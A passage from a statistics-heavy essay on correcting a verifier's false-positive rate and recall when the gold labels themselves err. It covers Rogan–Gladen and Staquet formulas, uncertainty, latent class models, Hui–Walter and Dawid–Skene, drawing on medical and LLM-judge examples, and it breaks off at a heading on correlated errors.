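We assume independence when we use the same β and α for the accepted responses as for all responses. If the labels' error rates were different for accepted responses, the first row would still be right, but the second would be wrong.

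Writing the steps out with the cell counts a, b, c and d, and N for their total, gives two short formulas:

recall = [a − α(a + b)] / [(a + c) − αN]

false-positive rate = [b − β(a + b)] / [(b + d) − βN]

The corrected false-positive rate in the audit is (384 − 288)/(10,200 − 600) = 96/9,600 = 1%. The 288 is the number of accepted responses that would be wrongly labeled incorrect if every accepted response were correct.

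Recall doesn't depend on β, and the false-positive rate doesn't depend on α. A team that only needs the false-positive rate can therefore spend its whole re-labelling budget on estimating β.

### Older formulas and a matrix

Gart and Buck published a correction for recall and specificity in 1966, twelve years before Rogan and Gladen. Their formula for recall looks quite different. With L = π(1 − α − β), it is

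recall = [(1 − α)a/N + αd/N − α(1 − α − L)] / L

By the Rogan–Gladen formula, L also equals the gold-correct share minus α. Substituting this, multiplying the numerator and denominator by N, and cancelling gives (a − α(a + b)) / ((a + c) − αN), as before. Staquet and colleagues wrote the same numerator as (a + b)(1 − α) − b. Sherwin solved the equations for the apparent rates with an online calculator and found the result equivalent to both.

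The 2026 paper by Choi and colleagues on auditing language models has a version in matrix form, for the case where the human labels used to calibrate a judge are themselves imperfect. Let T and F be the numbers of truly correct and truly incorrect responses among those the verifier accepts. Then

a = (1 − β)T + αF

b = βT + (1 − α)F

The coefficients form a two-by-two matrix whose determinant is 1 − α − β. Inverting it gives

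T = [(1 − α)a − αb] / (1 − α − β)

F = [(1 − β)b − βa] / (1 − α − β)

For the worked audit, F = (0.97 × 384 − 0.03 × 9,216)/0.96 = 100, and applying the same matrix to c and d gives the 500 and 9,900 in the rejected row. The matrix form gives the same results as the short formulas, but it also extends to labels with more than two grades, for which there are no equivalent short formulas.

### When the assumed β is wrong

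We recovered the true false-positive rate exactly because we used the exact value of β. In the next table, we correct the same four counts using other values of β, keeping α at 1%.

| Assumed β | Corrected false-positive rate | Corrected precision | Corrected recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.88% | 96.9% | 95% |
| 2% | 1.96% | 97.9% | 95% |
| 3% (true value) | 1.00% | 99.0% | 95% |
| 4% | 0.00% | 100.0% | 95% |
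| 5% | −1.04% | 101.1% | 95% |

An error of one percentage point in β moves the corrected false-positive rate by about one point, which is as large as the rate itself. In general the multiplier is

π(r − f) / [(1 − π)(1 − α − β)]

In the worked audit, an error of one percentage point in β moves the answer by 0.98 points. It would move the answer by 0.11 points at a base rate of 10% and by 8.8 points at 90%. Late in training, when the base rate is high, an error of only a tenth of a point in β can therefore move the answer by almost a full point.

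A negative false-positive rate means that, apart from sampling noise, these error rates could not have produced the four counts. Of the 9,600 accepted responses, 384 (4.0%) have gold labels of incorrect. If 5% of correct responses were mislabeled as incorrect, that number would be about 480 even if the verifier had accepted only correct responses. Chance would change it by only about 20, which doesn't explain a shortfall of 96. Either β is below 5% on these responses or the errors are not independent. For example, if the verifier shared 200 of the labels' 400 errors instead of 16, b would be 200 and the corrected rate would be −0.9% even with the correct β.

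Ausvet's online calculator page, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, likewise says that an estimate below zero or above one is inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. Assuming independence, this gives two quick checks for an audit: β can't exceed b/(a + b), and α can't exceed c/(c + d). In the worked audit, these limits are 4.0% and 5.6%. If b is zero, any positive β gives a negative rate.

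Many people would set the negative figure to zero, which hides from readers that the inputs contradicted the data. With β = 5%, they would report a verifier with no false positives. Sherwin's paper has a worked example of this. A test flags 50 of 110 patients, and the reference calls 12 of those 50 healthy. The reference misses 25% of disease, so it should call at least 12.5 of the 50 healthy on average, even if all 50 have the disease. The formula gives a specificity of 101.5%, and the paper reports 1.00. The shortfall of half a patient is well within chance, but the reported figure makes the test look perfect.

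Truncating negative estimates to zero also biases averages upward. If f is 0.1% and the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, about three audits in ten will give a negative estimate. Over many audits, the untruncated estimates average 0.1%, while the truncated ones average 0.14%. It is better to report the negative estimate with its interval.

### How uncertain a corrected rate is

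For a corrected share of n responses, with α and β known exactly, the variance is

s(1 − s) / [n(1 − α − β)²]

Correction therefore multiplies the variance by one over the square of the labels' J. The increase is 9% when J is 0.96, and it grows quickly as the labels get worse. Choi and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 as a judge of answers to MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images. It accepted 84.4% of correct answers and 40.2% of incorrect ones. If a team used such a judge for its gold labels, J would be 0.442, and the team would need about five times as many responses to get the same standard error.

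This factor understates the loss of precision in the false-positive rate. When f and β are small, the rate's standard error is roughly √b / [(b + d) − βN]. In the worked audit that is √384/9,600, or 0.20 points, compared with 0.10 points if the labels were perfect. Most of the increase comes from chance variation between audits in the number of label errors counted as false positives, which here account for 285 of the 384. At a base rate of 95%, b would be about 551, of which only 10 would be real false positives. The standard error would then be about 2.4 points even if β were known exactly, and roughly one audit in three would give a negative estimate.

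Usually β is itself an estimate. If it comes from m truly correct responses that an adjudicator re-labelled, in a set separate from the audit, then

variance of corrected f ≈ b/[(b + d) − βN]² + (multiplier)² × β(1 − β)/m

where the multiplier is the one above. The table applies this to the worked audit.

| Truly correct responses behind the estimate of β | Standard error of β | 95% interval for f |
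|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.98 points | −0.9% to 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.54 points | −0.1% to 2.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.24 points | 0.4% to 1.6% |
| β known exactly | 0 | 0.6% to 1.4% |

With m = 1,000, the interval would still be about two points wide even if the audit set were infinitely large. The interval for precision also depends on the uncertainty in α, but the formula of Choi and colleagues weights that uncertainty by the square of the share of incorrect responses, a weight of about one in ten thousand at 99% precision.

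In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) in an East African survey had a positive rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, which serves as the calibration sample, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given one false positive among 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance arises because the calibration sample included only 32 uninfected people.

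These intervals use a normal approximation, which is poor near zero. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's own interval performs badly for this reason, while the other frequentist intervals it considers treat sensitivity and specificity as known. Edwards and colleagues mention one alternative, the bootstrap, which does not need this approximation. It resamples both the audit set and the re-labelled set with replacement many times, recomputes the corrected rate each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

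If the re-labelled responses are a random sample of the audit set itself, a team shouldn't use this correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simple share, that adjusting the average directly with the re-labelled responses has a smaller large-sample variance than estimating the error rates and inverting them.

### A comparison of two corrections

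Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, used simulation to compare the Staquet formulas with a pair they attribute to a 1996 paper by Brenner. Both pairs take the reference's sensitivity and specificity as known. The simulations drew 200 random samples at each of several sizes between 50 and 1,000 patients, with a prevalence of 30% and independent errors. There were three scenarios:

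| Scenario | Test: sensitivity, specificity | Reference: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Reference better | 0.8, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.9 |
| Test better | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.7 |
| Equal | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9 |

The Staquet estimates were accurate in all three. When the test was better than the reference, they were slightly too high in small samples, and the paper recommends more than 200 patients for that case. The Brenner estimates of sensitivity were too low by more than 0.1 throughout. Overall, the Brenner correction was worse than no correction.

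Umemneku Chikere and colleagues then varied the prevalence from 0 to 1 in the first scenario. The Staquet correction stayed approximately unbiased over most of the range, but at prevalences below 0.1 or above 0.9 its estimates could fall outside 0 to 1. At prevalences of 0.01 and 0.02 the mean estimated sensitivity was in the trillions, and the paper's plot omits those points.

The denominator causes this. At a prevalence of 1%, a reference that wrongly flags 10% of healthy people calls about 108 of 1,000 patients ill, and the formula subtracts 100 from that count. Chance moves the count up or down by about 10, so the difference can be negative or close to zero, and dividing by a number close to zero gives an enormous result. A verifier's false-positive rate has the same problem when nearly all responses are correct. The limits of 0.1 and 0.9 are not a general rule, because the risk depends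 on the sample size and the reference's error rates. An audit of 20,000 responses with β = 3% has a denominator safely away from zero at a base rate of 95%, although its estimate of f is then too noisy to be useful.

The Staquet and Brenner corrections both failed when the test's and the reference's errors were correlated. One setting used a test with sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, a reference with 0.9 for both, and a covariance of 0.05 between their results among both the ill and the healthy. At a prevalence of 30%, these figures imply that the uncorrected sensitivity would be 82% and the Staquet-corrected sensitivity 101%, when the true value is 80%. Staquet's correction did better than Brenner's when the covariance was close to zero.

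Sherwin believes the 2021 paper misread Brenner, which would explain why the Brenner correction does so badly. Brenner's equations calculate apparent rates from known true ones. The algebra supports Sherwin's reading, because the "corrected sensitivity" attributed to Brenner has the same form as the formula for apparent recall, with the apparent rates in place of the true ones. Using it adds the labels' distortion a second time. In the 20,000-response audit, it would move the false-positive rate from 3.8% to 6.3%, away from the true 1%. The comparison is therefore good evidence about Staquet's formula but probably little evidence about Brenner's.

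The 2021 paper also re-analysed clinical data, including a study of tooth decay in which dentists' visual inspection was the reference. Inspection had a sensitivity of 79.6% and a specificity of 79.9% for early lesions, yet the dentists classed 92% of the teeth as diseased. With those error rates, they would have classed only 79.6% as diseased even if every tooth were diseased, so the corrected prevalence came out as 120%. One of the two devices under test, a laser pen, had a corrected specificity of 0.04. That value is possible, but it arises only because the numerator and denominator of the false-positive rate are both negative, about −44 and −46. Because two impossible counts can give a plausible rate, a team should check every corrected count.

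For deeper decay, the other device, a fluorescence camera, detected all 21 teeth that the inspection classified as diseased. Its corrected sensitivity was 109%, because with c = 0 any positive α gives a value above 100%. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say that dependent errors may cause such impossible values, but caution that independent errors can also produce them.

Their best-known case is a cell test for precancerous changes in the anal canal. Mathews, Cachay and colleagues (2010), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Anal Cytology*, compared the test with a biopsy in 261 patients with HIV. Both were positive in 40 patients, only the cell test in 22, only the biopsy in 22, and neither in 177. Taking the biopsy to have a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 91%, the corrections give:

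| | Uncorrected | Staquet | Brenner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Specificity | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

The choice of formula would change medical practice, since a test that misses half of cases can't rule out the disease. But the Staquet figure is less certain than the 2021 paper suggests. The paper gives it a 95% interval of 0.79 to 0.95, apparently by treating 0.89 as a plain proportion of the 62 patients with a positive biopsy. The correction raises the standard error to about 10 points, even if the biopsy's error rates are known exactly, so the interval runs from about 0.69 to above 1.

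### Error rates measured somewhere else

Nobody had measured how often an anal biopsy is wrong, so Mathews and colleagues used the error rates of cervical biopsies, which surgeons can check by removing the whole suspect area. They call it a hypothesis that these rates apply to anal biopsies. The same virus causes both conditions, but the anal canal is a collapsing cylinder and harder to see into, so a biopsy there may miss more disease.

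A lower biopsy sensitivity would change only the corrected specificity of the cell test. The cell test's corrected sensitivity depends quite steeply on the biopsy's specificity. If that specificity were 93% instead of 91%, the corrected sensitivity would be 82%, and at 89% it would be almost 100%. Under other assumptions about the biopsy, Mathews and colleagues obtained sensitivities of 66%, 74% and 47% from the same patients. They lean towards a sensitivity of 89% but say they don't know which estimate is best.

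Edwards and colleagues think a lack of suitable information about sensitivity and specificity is perhaps the biggest obstacle to using the estimator. The error rates have to hold in the data being corrected, and they may not, because β, like recall, depends on the mix of responses. Suppose annotators wrongly reject 1% of correct numerical answers and 9% of correct algebraic ones, because an equivalent expression is easy to overlook. If a quarter of the correct answers in an audit set are algebraic, β is 3%. If half are algebraic in a calibration set, β is 5%. Both figures are accurate for their own sets, but using the 5% in the worked audit changes the estimated false-positive rate from 1% to −1%.

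The obvious fix is to estimate β and correct the counts separately for each kind of response, then add up the corrected counts. Edwards and colleagues recommend the same for groups of patients when a test's accuracy varies between them. Correcting each kind separately also removes one source of dependence between the verifier's errors and the labels' errors, which arises when both do worse on algebraic answers. It requires re-labelling more responses, because every kind needs its own sample.

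β and α are still safer to carry over than the labels' predictive values, which change with the base rate even if β and α stay the same.

A team that has to borrow β can report the corrected rate over every value it finds credible. Edwards and colleagues advise excluding values inconsistent with the data. In the worked audit, someone who believed β was between 2% and 5% would drop everything above 4% and report a false-positive rate between 0% and 2%. Before relying on the 4% cut-off, they would need to check why they thought β could be as high as 5%. If they had good reason, the verifier and the labels probably share errors, in which case the whole reported range is too low.

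## Estimating error rates from several imperfect labels: latent class models and Dawid–Skene

A team with no trusted labels and no β to borrow can still estimate error rates if each response has several imperfect labels. If two sources make their errors independently, they can agree more often than chance only because both depend on true correctness. How strongly each pair of sources agrees therefore helps us estimate how accurate each source is. Statisticians call this a latent class model because the true class of each response is latent, or unobserved.

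### The likelihood and the number of unknowns

The model treats every source of labels alike, including the verifier. Source j accepts a truly correct response with probability rⱼ and a truly incorrect one with probability fⱼ. For the gold labels, r is 1 − β and f is α. Let xⱼ be 1 if source j accepts a response and 0 if it rejects it. If R sources err independently, the probability of a particular pattern of labels is

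P(x₁, …, x_R) = π × ∏ rⱼ^xⱼ (1 − rⱼ)^(1 − xⱼ) + (1 − π) × ∏ fⱼ^xⱼ (1 − fⱼ)^(1 − xⱼ)

The first term covers the case where the response is correct and the second the case where it is incorrect. In the worked audit, the verifier and the gold label both accept a response with probability 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.4608, which gives the 9,216 of 20,000 seen earlier. Multiplying the pattern probabilities of all the responses gives the likelihood, and the maximum likelihood estimates are the values of π, r and f that maximize it. Stan's *data coding models*, a guide to fitting such models, explains that a missing label adds no factor to the product, so not every annotator has to label every response.

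R sources can produce 2ᴿ patterns. The pattern counts have a fixed total, so they provide 2ᴿ − 1 free numbers. The unknowns are π and two error rates per source.

| Design | Free numbers | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two sources, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Three sources, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four sources, one population | 15 | 9 |
| Two sources, two populations, same error rates in both | 6 | 6 |
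| Two sources, three populations, same error rates in all | 9 | 7 |
| Two sources, two populations, error rates free to differ | 6 | 10 |

Hui and Walter (1980) are best known for the design in the fourth row, which they presented in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*. It works only because each source's error rates stay the same across populations. If they may differ, each new population adds three numbers and five unknowns, so two sources are never enough, however many populations a team collects.

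Having at least as many equations as unknowns is necessary but doesn't guarantee a unique solution. If the two populations have the same base rate, for instance, the second gives the same equations as the first.

### Why three sources are enough

Source A accepts a share f_A of incorrect responses and a share f_A + J_A of correct ones, where J_A is its Youden's J. Under independence, A and B vary together only because both depend on Y, and the variance of Y is π(1 − π). So

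cov(A, B) = π(1 − π) J_A J_B

The left side is observable because it is the share of responses that both sources accept, minus the product of the shares that each accepts. In the worked audit, it is 0.4608 − 0.48 × 0.49 = 0.2256, which equals the right side, 0.25 × 0.94 × 0.96.

One covariance can't separate J_A from J_B, because a good source paired with a poor one gives the same product as two middling ones. A third source, C, provides two more covariances, and then

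cov(A, B) × cov(A, C) / cov(B, C) = π(1 − π) J_A²

B and C have cancelled out. The same step works for each source, so only π is left to find. We can find it from how often all three sources agree. The average product of their deviations from their means is π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) J_A J_B J_C. If the J's are positive, dividing this by the square root of the product of the three covariances gives (1 − 2π)/√(π(1 − π)).

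Walter and Irwig give real data for trying this. Three radiologists independently checked the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. The first flagged 88 men, the second 116 and the third 85.

| Readers | Men both flagged | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 46 | 0.02362 |
| 1 and 3 | 53 | 0.02871 |
| 2 and 3 | 45 | 0.02315 |

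For the first reader, π(1 − π)J² is 0.02362 × 0.02871 / 0.02315 = 0.0293. Thirty-four men were flagged by all three readers, and with that count the formula for threefold agreement gives π = 5.4%. Then π(1 − π) is 0.0515 and J is 0.754. The first reader flagged 5.2% of the men, which equals f + πJ, so f is 1.1% and r is 76.5%. Walter and Irwig maximised the likelihood numerically and got the same result, a false-positive rate of 1.1% and a miss rate of 23.5%.

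The miss rate has a standard error of 11 points, even with 1,692 men, because only about 92 of them had the condition. When Walter and Irwig instead treated the readers' majority opinion as the truth, the first reader's miss rate was only 14.5%. The majority rule classifies men with thickening as healthy when two or three readers miss it, so it doesn't count those misses.

For a verifier audit, the third source could be a language-model judge. If a judge with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% also labels the 20,000 responses in the worked audit, and all three sources err independently, the latent class model estimates the verifier's false-positive rate with a standard error of about 0.12 percentage points, compared with 0.10 for perfect labels. It needs no outside information about β. A mediocre judge therefore seems to help a lot, but the gain depends entirely on the independence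 assumption. If 100 of the responses that all three sources accept are really incorrect, the counts don't change, so the estimate stays at 1% although the true rate is about 2%.

With three sources, the counts cannot reveal that error, because the model has seven unknowns and can fit the seven independent counts exactly. Walter and Irwig note that their results are also consistent with correlated errors between the first and third readers. A fourth source leaves six degrees of freedom, which allow a test of whether the model fits. Walter and Irwig consider three to five observers a reasonable compromise, since the computation grew quickly beyond that. Computation is hardly a constraint now, but it may be difficult to find a fifth source whose errors are independent of those of the other four.

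### Why Youden's J has to be positive

If every J changes sign, every pairwise covariance stays the same. The whole likelihood also stays the same if we swap the two classes, replacing π with 1 − π and exchanging each source's r with its f. The counts in the worked audit fit a verifier with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, but they fit one with 1% recall and a 95% false-positive rate equally well if the gold labels' r and f are exchanged too. From the data, we can identify two groups of responses but not which group is the correct one.

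The analyst has to supply that information as an assumption. Hui and Walter require the standard test's J to be positive, which they call reasonable if the test has any practical value. Assuming this for one source is enough, because the signs of the covariances then determine the sign of J for the others.

A source with a J of zero can't be used, because its covariances are all zero and the formula for the other two sources divides by zero. With a weak source, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so estimates can again fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The model also rules out three negative covariances, or one negative and two positive. If an audit shows either pattern and chance can't explain it, the errors aren't independent.

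### Two sources in two populations

Hui and Walter's design replaces the third source with a second population. Each source's acceptance share is f + πJ, so the difference in this share between the two populations is J times the difference in base rates. Call the difference for the first source Δ_A and the difference for the second Δ_B. Then in each population

cov(A, B) / (Δ_A × Δ_B) = π(1 − π) / (π₂ − π₁)²

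Here π is that population's base rate. Both J's cancel, leaving two equations for the two base rates. The error rates then follow from the base rates.

The original example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people from a sanatorium in Missouri. The estimated base rates were 2.7% and 71.7%.

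| | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Miss rate in patients with proven tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantoux | 0.7% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Tine | 1.6% | 3.1% | 3.3% |

The last column comes from 362 patients whose infection had been confirmed by bacterial culture. The agreement is good, but it is weaker support than it looks because the results come from the same publication as the sanatorium data. They also don't measure false positives, since every patient was infected. Hui and Walter write that independence is reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. But both of their tests are skin tests read in the same way, so an infected person whose skin reacts weakly could easily test negative on both.

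They also tried an older and simpler method on the same data. It treats the standard test as perfect, but measures the new test's false positive rate only where the disease is rare and its miss rate only where the disease is common. For the Tine test, this gave a false positive rate of 1.7% and a miss rate of 3.4%, close to the model's figures. The first half of this method corresponds to the earlier advice to audit a verifier's false positives on responses that are mostly wrong.

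The base rates have to be far apart. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, warn that the method can perform very poorly when the base rates are similar. If the worked audit is split into two populations of 10,000 with base rates of 25% and 75%, the standard error of the verifier's false-positive rate is about 0.2 percentage points, the same as when β is known exactly. With base rates of 45% and 55%, the standard error is about 1 percentage point, as large as the false-positive rate itself.

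### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

The model extends to more than two grades and to any number of annotators. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes each annotator with a confusion matrix. Its rows are the true classes, its columns are the labels, and each entry is the probability that the annotator gives that label to an item of that class. With two classes, one row holds r and 1 − r and the other holds f and 1 − f.

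If we knew the true classes, we could get the matrices by counting. If we knew the matrices, we could get the probability of each class for each item from Bayes' rule. The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between the two:

1. Take the current probability that each response is correct and use it as a fractional count. A response with probability 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a correct response and 0.2 of an incorrect one. The base rate is the average of these probabilities. An annotator's r is the total probability of the responses they accepted, divided by the total over everything they labelled. The rate f uses the remaining fractions in the same way.
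2. Take the new π, r and f and recompute each response's probability of being correct, which is the first term of the likelihood formula divided by the sum of both terms.

No round ever lowers the likelihood. Dawid and Skene call the method slow but sure.

The result depends on the starting guess, because the likelihood can have several peaks and the algorithm climbs the nearest one. A sensible starting probability for each response is the share of annotators who accepted it. This also avoids the mirror-image problem, as long as most annotators do better than chance. Walter and Irwig started from majority opinions, and their fit converged in three rounds. If every response starts with the same probability, the algorithm never moves, because each annotator's r equals their f. The labels then carry no information, and the second step returns the probabilities it was given. The usual precaution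 is to run the algorithm from several starts and keep the result with the highest likelihood.

Sparse labels can also make an annotator's estimated f zero. This happens if, in some round, every response they accepted is estimated to have no chance of being incorrect. The second step then gives those responses a probability of 1 of being correct, and no later round can change that. Adding a small invented count to every cell, which amounts to a weak prior, prevents this.

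Dawid and Skene's example was a set of ratings by five anaesthetists, who judged from a standard form how fit each of 45 patients was for a general anaesthetic, on a scale from one to four. The first anaesthetist rated every form three times, several weeks apart, and the others rated each form once, so there are 315 ratings in all. The model has 63 unknowns, with twelve for each anaesthetist and three for the shares of patients in each class. Few patients were in the worst classes, so the corresponding rows of the matrices are estimated from only a few people. The model also treats the first anaesthetist's three ratings as independent given the patient's true fitness, which is hard to believe when one person read the same form three times. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which describes a software package for such models, still uses these ratings as an example.

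### When the majority is wrong

The second step also labels each response, and its label can differ from the majority vote. Suppose half of all responses are correct, and three annotators each err equally often on correct and incorrect responses, two of them 10% of the time and the third 1% of the time. If the first two accept a response and the third rejects it, the second step labels the response incorrect, although the majority accepted it.

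If the response is correct, the two accept and the third rejects with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0081. If it is incorrect, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The base rate of 50% cancels, so

P(correct) = 0.0081 / (0.0081 + 0.0099) = 0.45

The careful annotator's rejection narrowly outweighs the other two annotators' acceptances. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that the response is correct by 9, and the rejection divides them by 99. With a base rate above 55%, the acceptances would outweigh the rejection.

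The radiologists' error rates differ less, but the difference still matters. With Walter and Irwig's fitted rates, a man whom only the first reader flagged has about a 27% chance of having the condition. A man whom only the second reader flagged has a 6% chance, because that reader raises three times as many false alarms as the first. Majority voting would label both men healthy despite this difference.

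A probability of 0.45 shouldn't be recorded as a gold label of "incorrect" without the probability. If a team rounds the probabilities and then computes the verifier's rates, the rounded labels have their own β and α, which distort those rates as described earlier. The fractional counts avoid this, and they already give the verifier's r and f if the verifier is one of the sources.

### Two populations of responses for one verifier

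A verifier and a set of gold labels are two sources, so Hui and Walter's design needs only two groups of responses with different base rates. A team can easily get such groups by separating easy prompts from hard ones, collecting answers from a weak and a strong model, or sampling the same model early and late in training.

The harder requirement is that neither the verifier's error rates nor the gold labels' differ between the two groups. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues tested whether the error rates of verifiers that saw no reference answer vary with problem difficulty and, separately, with the model writing the answers. Each factor changed at least one of the verifier's two rates.

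Recall is lower on hard problems. In the same study, Gupta and Joshi found that judges rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and on hard problems their own answer is often wrong. The true-negative rate showed no clear trend with difficulty.

The false-positive rate changes with the strength of the model that wrote the answers, while recall rises only slightly. On mathematics, the true-negative rate of one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, fell from 0.68 for answers by Llama-3.1-8B to 0.17 for answers by Qwen3-32B. Weak models make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models carry an early error through an otherwise consistent solution.

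As an example of the effect on the estimates, suppose a verifier has a recall of 95% and the two false-positive rates that Zhou and colleagues found. The gold labels err independently at the rates in the worked audit, and the weak model is right 30% of the time and the strong one 80%. With unlimited data, the two-population solution is as follows.

| | True value | Hui–Walter estimate |
|---|---|---|
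| Verifier's recall | 95% | 95% |
| Verifier's false-positive rate | 32% (weak), 83% (strong) | 26% |
| Gold false-rejection rate, β | 3% | 19% |
| Gold false-acceptance rate, α | 1% | 1% |
| Base rate, weak model | 30% | 36% |
| Base rate, strong model | 80% | 97% |

The estimated false-positive rate is lower than both true rates. The verifier accepts most of the strong model's wrong answers, which the gold labels mark as wrong. The solution counts most of these as correct answers that were mislabeled. Every estimate is a possible value and the six numbers fit exactly, so the team has no sign of the error.

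Two of the estimates are still right. If only the verifier's false-positive rate differs between the groups, the solution still gives its correct recall and the correct α for the gold labels. If only its recall differs, the solution gives its correct false-positive rate and the correct β. A split by difficulty is therefore the better choice for estimating a false-positive rate, at least for judges like these. Suppose recall is 51% on hard problems and 99.4% on easy ones, the false-positive rate is 32% on both, and the other figures are as before. The solution then gives a false-positive rate of exactly 32%, but it also gives a recall of 105%, which shows that an assumption has failed. Software that keeps every rate between 0 and 100% would hide the impossible value and shift the other estimates.

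This correction requires the gold labels' error rates to stay constant, and they probably don't. Human labelers presumably also make more mistakes on hard problems. Verifiers that compare answers with a key may have steadier error rates than judges do, but few audits have checked.

Medical studies also raise the concern that a test's sensitivity may differ between populations. De Bronsvoort, Bagninbom and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, applied the method to 1,473 cattle from 13 administrative areas and then refitted it separately for each of the two study regions. The estimates were similar, and they concluded that the tests performed consistently. This is weak evidence that sensitivity was constant, however. Even with all the cattle, the 95% interval for one test's sensitivity ran from 66% to 99%, and intervals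 that wide would overlap even if the true values were quite different.

A verifier audit can do this check better because responses cost less to collect than data on cattle. With three or more groups, the data provide more independent counts than there are unknown rates, so the model's fit can be tested. A poor fit shows that some error rate varies between groups or that the label sources' errors are correlated. With three sources of labels, a team can drop the assumption that error rates are the same in every group and solve for each group separately.

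### A trial on machine-learning classifiers

Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, tested the two-population method on classifiers for which they had the true labels, so they could check the estimates. They fitted it with uniform priors by Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly draws plausible values.

The first data set described 569 breast tumours. A random forest and a support vector classifier were trained on separate columns of the data, in the hope of making their errors independent, and both were tested on 369 tumours. There was only one population, so a clustering method was used to divide the tumours into two groups by their measurements.

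| Breast tumours | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest: false-positive rate | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Random forest: miss rate | 31.0% | 21.1% |
| Support vector classifier: false-positive rate | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Support vector classifier: miss rate | 45.3% | 45.1% |
| Malignant share, first group | 81.9% | 63.5% |
| Malignant share, second group | 3.5% | 12.2% |

The 95% intervals contained all four error rates but neither base rate. A likely reason, based on Slote and Lee's counts, is that the classifiers' miss rates differed between the two groups. The second group had 180 tumours, of which about 22 were malignant, and the random forest flagged only 10 tumours there. It therefore caught fewer than half of that group's malignant tumours, against at least 85% in the first group. The rates differed because clustering on the measurements had put the malignant tumours that looked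 malignant in one group and those that looked benign in the other. Dividing responses by how confident or polished they look would probably make a verifier's miss rates differ between groups too.

The second data set held census records, with women and men as the two populations, and the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The estimated base rates were good, at 8.4% for women (true value 11.0%) and 31.6% for men (true value 30.5%). The error-rate estimates were poor, and none of their intervals contained the true value. The two classifiers' false-positive rates were estimated at 0.8% and 1.0%, but the true values were 5.8% and 9.4%. The random forest's miss rate was estimated at 20.7%, but the true value was 47.7%.

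All four estimates were too low, as one would expect if the classifiers often made the same mistakes, because agreement between classifiers counts as evidence of correctness under the model. The error rates also differed between the populations. The random forest flagged 158 of the 2,126 women, but its overall false-positive rate would imply about 178 false positives alone among them.

Slote and Lee write that the true parameters fell inside the intervals for each data set, but their tables contradict this. Elsewhere they describe the results more modestly, as promising for rough order-of-magnitude estimates. In an experiment on streaming data, the method estimated a balanced accuracy of 0.96 for the random forest and 0.73 for the support vector machine. The error rates they report imply 0.84 for the random forest and 0.88 for the support vector machine, so the method ranked the worse model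 higher. An error by a factor of seven to nine, as in the census data, would make the estimate useless for a verifier with a false-positive rate near 1%.

### Independence among similar responses

A weaker form of the independence assumption might be easier to satisfy. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) is written for social scientists who use language models to label texts and then run regressions on the labels. Even labels that are more than 90% accurate can badly bias such a regression. Existing corrections rely on a sample of gold labels. Egami and Shin instead use three or more imperfect labels per text.

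They criticise Dawid and Skene's assumption because it rules out shared sources of error, such as a document that is hard for every model. Their version requires the models' labels to be independent only among texts with the same true label and observed features, which can include length, language, estimated difficulty or an embedding (a list of numbers that summarises a text's content). Error rates can then vary between texts as well as between models.

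In a verifier audit, this would mean fitting the three-source model separately within groups of similar responses, for example by answer type and difficulty. Like the separate corrections for numerical and algebraic answers, this removes the dependence that arises when all the sources do worse on one type. If all three sources instead pass fluent proofs with a missing step, the grouping would have to use a feature that indicates whether a step is missing, and a team that could compute that feature would have little need for the judges.

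Egami and Shin suggest ways to make the assumption more plausible, such as using models from different families and randomly varying the prompts. When each text has more than three labels, they use the extra information to test the assumption. They report valid inference in simulations and good performance on real data where the assumption held only approximately. But they usually estimate a regression coefficient, and a small remaining dependence matters much more when estimating a false-positive rate of 1%.

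They regard their method as a complement to gold labels, since their method makes assumptions about the models' errors and gold labels require assumptions about label quality, and they describe how to combine the two. Combining them seems the sensible choice for a verifier audit, because a few hundred careful labels on responses that all the sources accepted would check directly for the shared errors that the statistical model assumes away.

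## When the verifier and the gold labels make the same mistakes

When sources make the same mistakes, a latent class model estimates error rates that are too low, because it treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy. Modeling the shared errors would address this, but the counts would then no longer determine the error rates.

### A covariance for each class

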